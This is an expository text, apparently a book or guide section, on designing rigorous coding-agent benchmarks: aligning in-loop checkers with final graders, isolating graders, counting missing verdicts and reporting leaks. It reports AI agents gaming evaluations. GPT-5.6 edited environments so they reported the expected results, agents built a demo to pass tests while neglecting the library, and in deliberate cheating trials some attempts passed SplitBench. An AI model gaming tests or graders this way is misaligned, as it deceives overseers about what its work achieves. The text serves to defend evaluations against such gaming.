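An audit finds mismatches after a system has run. Someone designing an evaluation can prevent many of them, but first has to weigh keeping the loop and the final grader consistent against keeping them independent. If they run identical checks, they give every program the same verdict, but the system then optimises against the grader, like the agents that built a demo to pass 222 browser tests and neglected the library. If the checks are independent, the system cannot tune its code to the grader, so the grader's score stays informative. But the checks can diverge until the grader requires something that is in neither the task description nor the loop's checks.

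Even slight access to the grader changes what a score measures. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* gives coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the agent's own earlier code, and runs hidden tests after every request. Ten agents completed 51% of the chains on average when they learned nothing about the results, and 59% when they were told only that verification had failed and were allowed one repair after each failed request. The gain was real, because the finished code still had to pass the hidden tests, but the higher score measures an agent whose supervisor can recognise a wrong answer. An agent that can query the grader freely may also work out the hidden cases from the grader's responses, which *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) counts as a separate kind of exposure from reading hidden files.

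### What to share and what to keep apart

A reasonable rule is to have the loop's checker and the final grader share the definition of an acceptable program, but to keep out of the loop anything that would reveal the answers or let the system influence the verdict.

| Part of the check | Loop and grader |
|---|---|
| Language and tool versions | Share |
| Compiler flags | Share |
| Error classes that count | Share, with listed exceptions for unfinished code |
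| Task statement | Share |
| Test inputs and expected outputs | Share some, hide the rest |
| Process that decides the score | Keep apart |
| Write access to the tests | Grader's operator only |

Telling a system that the grader runs TypeScript 5.9.3 gives it no unfair advantage, and a system that has to guess may write good code for the wrong version. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this problem in MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions whose prompt does not give the Python or PyTorch version. The same reasoning applies to flags and error classes. A developer who wants code that compiles in strict mode would say so, and a benchmark that hides the setting partly measures whether the system guesses it correctly.

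The task statement is harder to share properly, because hidden tests may depend on details it leaves out. In BOBA, a language model wrote each statement from the original developers' tests. Three models from different families then judged whether the statement gave an engineer enough information to pass those tests. They agreed immediately on 4,989 of 6,688 statements, and the researchers had most of the others rewritten.

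Some hidden tests still checked for things the statement did not require. In 14 chains, a model failed a hidden test when it built on its own earlier code but passed the same test when it built on the developers' code, so the test relied on something in the developers' code. The researchers dropped those chains, which they found only because they had run the same requests on both kinds of code.

An evaluation should show the system some test cases and hide the rest. Without examples, the system may misread the required output format, but if it sees every case, it can write code that handles only those inputs. The hidden cases should test only the stated requirements, on new inputs.

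### A grader outside the system's reach

Every method in a comparison should be scored by the same final grader with nothing filtered out. Zhou and colleagues did this in their experiments, applying filters only during the intermediate search. The grader also needs protection from the code it grades, which may be able to change the tests or their results while it runs. For example, the standard SWE-bench harness applies a patch in a fresh container (an isolated copy of a computing environment) but reads the verdict from a log that the patched code can write to.

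Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, separate running the tests from judging the results. Their framework, SplitBench, works as follows:

1. The agent works in its own environment.
2. When it finishes, SplitBench copies its work into a fresh environment, with a new one for each test or group of tests.
3. A grading program outside that environment sends in the test inputs. A small adapter runs the agent's code on them and sends back the outputs.
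4. The grading program compares the outputs with the expected answers, which never leave it.

One task involves adding a feature to a simple scripting language, and one of its tests takes every second letter of "abcdef", which should give "ace". The environment that runs the agent's code receives the expression to evaluate, but the expected result stays with the grading program, so the agent's code cannot mark its own answer correct.

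The separation does not improve the tests themselves. When Houlamy and colleagues had agents try to pass the tasks by cheating, SplitBench rejected 75% of the attempts. Most of the attempts it accepted got through because the original tests were weak.

BOBA uses a simpler separation, running the grader in a second container that receives only the agent's version history. The grader restores the test files from frozen copies before each run, then runs the agent's code in a disposable copy of the project, under an account without special permissions.

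The researchers adopted this design after a failure of their own. For each chain, they had to build an environment in which the original developers' patches passed every hidden test. Of 397 environments, 225 passed on the first try. GPT-5.6 then edited the build files of the others until the check passed, and succeeded for 167. An audit found that some of these repairs had passed by making the environment report the results the check expected. This was possible because the check ran inside the environment it was testing, so GPT-5.6's edits could determine its result. The researchers dropped 32 environments and rebuilt the grader.

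Full separation is not always practical. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior-level engineering work, the grader works in the agent's container. It is a language model that inspects the code, runs it and sometimes opens the application in a browser. The benchmark copies in the marking criteria only after the agent has finished, and the grader treats the project's test results as evidence, never as the score. It can also see the agent's changes beside the test output, so it may notice an altered test. This protection depends on the model's judgement, unlike SplitBench's, which depends on where the answers are stored.

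### One configuration file

Many mismatches begin when someone sets up the loop and the grader in different scripts and later changes only one. A single file can define the check for both, with any relaxation in the loop listed as an exception. The team with the TypeScript translator from the last section might write:

```yaml
check:
  environment: sha256:4f1c...
  compiler: typescript 5.9.3
  strict: true
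  discarded_errors: []
  time_limit_seconds: 60
  accept_if: exit code is zero

loop_exceptions:
  - time_limit_seconds: 5
    reason: the loop runs this check many times
    on_timeout: run again with the full limit
```

The grader reads only the first part, and the loop reads both. Any other difference between them is a bug, which a script can look for. The team removed the old filter on TS2345 errors because they could not give a reason for it. Their loop checks only finished files, so no later code will correct a wrong argument. For a loop that checks unfinished files, the second part could list TS2304, the error for an unknown name, as an exception that ends when the file is complete.

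The long code on the "environment" line is a digest, a number calculated from the contents of a packaged environment. Benchmarks often instead use a tag such as "latest", which the owner can later attach to a different package. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. Agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. None of the twelve agent papers fully specified its test harness, mainly because they used changeable tags. *Protocol-Driven Development* (2026) argues that checkers need at least as much trust as the systems that build and release software, because checkers decide what gets accepted. It suggests versioning them too.

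Pinning also prevents drift. OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, used live websites, and its grader looked for particular page elements. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section. This lowered one agent's measured score on that section by 28 percentage points.

### When the grader returns no verdict

A grader may crash, run out of time or find no tests to run. Suppose that, of 100 programs, 60 pass, 30 fail and 10 get no verdict. Leaving out the ten gives a pass rate of 67%, and counting them as passes gives 70%. The safe score is 60%, with the ten reported separately, because otherwise a system could gain from writing programs that the grader cannot handle.

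BOBA counts each test as passed only if its result is literally "passed". A skipped, missing or crashed test is a failure, and so is an attempt that leaves no final version of the code.

The rule is unfair if the evaluator's own machine caused the crash. In that case, the evaluator can rerun the grader on the same saved copy, under a rerun policy fixed in advance. Rerunning only the failures until they pass would be wrong, because an unreliable test would eventually pass by luck. In its task checks, BOBA treated a failure followed by a pass as proof that the task was unreliable, and dropped four chains for this reason.

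When programs are graded by proof, the whole result can depend on how missing verdicts are counted. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for 189 tasks in Lean, and 142 passed the tests. The model then had 50 attempts to prove each of these programs correct and, if that failed, 50 to prove it wrong. It proved 29 correct and none wrong, which left 113 with no verdict.

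The success rate is therefore 15% if success requires a proof and 75% if passing the tests is enough. Amrollahi and colleagues put the 113 in a separate category and accept that most are probably correct. The 15% is a sound figure for "proved correct within the budget", but it would be misleading as the share of correct programs.

### Tests left behind in the repository

An evaluator can also leak hidden tests by accident. BOBA ran an experiment twice to test whether agents do worse when they build on their own code than on the original developers' code, if both have passed the hidden tests.

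In the first run, the grader applied its tests inside the agent's container and saved the result, so when the agent started the next request, the repository still contained the developers' tests for all the earlier requests, but not for the new one. In the second run, the researchers copied the agent's files before any hidden test entered the container, graded the copy and then deleted it.

GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 had success rates 4 to 5 points higher when the earlier tests were visible, whichever code they built on. The tests showed when the models had broken earlier behaviour and revealed names and conventions that later tests assumed. Technical problems affected one run each for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so changes in their success rates are weak evidence of the leak's effect.

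The difference between the agents' code and the developers' code changed by only −0.4 to +1.5 points across the four models, and every confidence interval included zero. The first run had therefore given a sound comparison but inflated success rates.

The comparison remained valid because the leak helped both sides equally. In the second run, the agents' success on their own code differed from their success on the developers' code by −3.6 to +0.8 points across eleven models. If the tests had been visible on only one side, the leak's effect would have been larger than any of these differences.

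Real projects normally keep their old tests in the repository, so the first run is realistic too. But its success rates are not comparable to those from a benchmark that hides the tests.

### Building with visible tests and reporting hidden ones

In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) builds the split between visible and hidden tests into the generation process. The method produces prompts for tool-using agents, such as customer-support agents, rather than programs, but its loop has the same structure. One model turns a written specification into tests, and another edits the prompt until it passes the visible ones, which make up 40–70% of the total. The hidden tests run only afterwards, and the loop never uses their results.

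Rehan chooses which tests to hide instead of splitting them at random. For each decision in the specification, Rehan keeps the main case visible and hides rewordings and boundary cases, such as an order for exactly the refund limit. The same model can write the tests and edit the prompt, but only in separate sessions with access to different files. In a single session, the hidden tests would still be in the model's context when it edited the prompt.

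In 11 of 12 trials with the original specifications, the loop produced a prompt that passed every visible test. These prompts passed 97% of the hidden tests on average. Rehan then changed the specifications and had the loop update the prompts. This time the loop succeeded in 7 of 12 trials, and the average hidden pass rate was 78%. The visible pass rate for successful trials was 100% both times, so it did not reflect the decline. The hidden averages also exclude the failed trials, so readers also need the number of successful trials.

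One model wrote both the visible and hidden tests, so the hidden tests can share any misreading in the visible ones. They also stop giving an independent score once the loop has used them. For agents in real use, Rehan recommends moving any hidden test that fails into the visible set and rebuilding the prompt. This should improve the product, but the next independent score will need new hidden tests.

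### What a paper should report

For the TypeScript translator before its repair, a full report would fit in a short table:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Final score | 64% (128 of 200) under TypeScript 5.9.3, strict mode, no errors discarded |
| In-loop pass rate | 75% (150 of 200) under the same compiler, TS2345 discarded, 5-second limit |
| Disagreements | 24 files passed only in the loop, and 2 passed only under the grader |
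| No verdict from the grader | 0 |
| Filters and reasons | TS2345: no reason recorded |

Each percentage is labeled with its oracle, so nobody can quote the 75% as the official result by mistake. The disagreements are also needed because the two rates alone would show only a net difference of 22 files, which hides the two false rejections.

The two rates must also describe the same programs. Amrollahi and colleagues plot test results and proof results for successive models on the same 20 tasks in one chart. The newer models pass nearly all the tests but complete under 10% of the proofs. But the tests check the model's own program, and the proofs are about a reference program supplied with the task. The gap between the two rates therefore reflects two different skills and cannot show how many programs the tests wrongly accepted.

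### What the checklists require

Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025 and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading, and none met every reporting requirement. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents a successor, the Agent-Eval Checklist.

| Measure | 2025 checklist | 2026 checklist |
|---|---|---|
| State tool versions | Yes | No |
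| Freeze the environment | Yes | No |
| Clear old data between tasks | Yes | No |
| Keep the answers from the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Run the grader outside the agent's environment | No | Yes |
| Make test files read-only | No | Yes |
| Keep crashed tasks in the total | No | Yes |
| Try an agent that does nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Use one final grader for every method | No | No |
| Report the in-loop pass rate, disagreements and filters | No | No |

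The two lists work best together. The 2025 list focuses on the agent's access to the answers, and Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified full marks for this, although the patched code could write to the log that held the verdict. The 2026 list addresses this risk more directly by having evaluators run the grading code elsewhere and copy the agent's work out before inspecting it. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) similarly follows the 2025 list by having a separate agent calculate every score on held-out data and never use scoring code from the agent under test.

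Neither list covers the last two rows, probably because both are for people who build benchmarks, while the in-loop checker is part of the system being tested. The closest item, in the 2025 list, is that developers should measure the effect of flaws they cannot remove. Anyone who reports a system's results has to cover those two rows themselves.

### What the stricter design costs

Strict checks take longer. In the proof experiment, each call to Lean could take up to two minutes, so 100 attempts could take more than three hours for one program. A loop can use its quick check for most steps and run the full one only before submitting. Strictness also leaves fewer tasks. BOBA started with 439 candidate chains and kept 280 after rejecting those with disputed statements, unreliable tests or faulty environments.

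A strict loop also wastes repairs if it makes no exceptions for unfinished code. Unnecessary repairs to finished code may do less harm, at least with recent agents. When the BOBA researchers rejected correct submissions at random, about 98% of the needless repairs left the code passing. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share of completed projects by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the feedback's benefit.

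A new grader also makes scores no longer directly comparable with older ones. Houlamy and colleagues measured the size of this effect when they converted two existing benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE. The new graders agreed with the old ones on 98.7% of attempts, so even if every disagreement went in the same direction, the overall pass rate on those attempts would change by only 1.3 percentage points. Coding agents did most of the conversion, at a median cost of about $10 per task.

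But 22 of the 202 tasks could not be converted, and a score on the remaining 180 is not comparable with an old score on all 202. An evaluator who has the old results for each task can recalculate the old score on the same 180. If the old outputs survive, the new grader can score them directly. In *sudo L7*, the grader stores a verdict for each criterion and the benchmark applies the weights later, so its developers can change the scoring rule without grading again, though changing the grader would still require the saved outputs.
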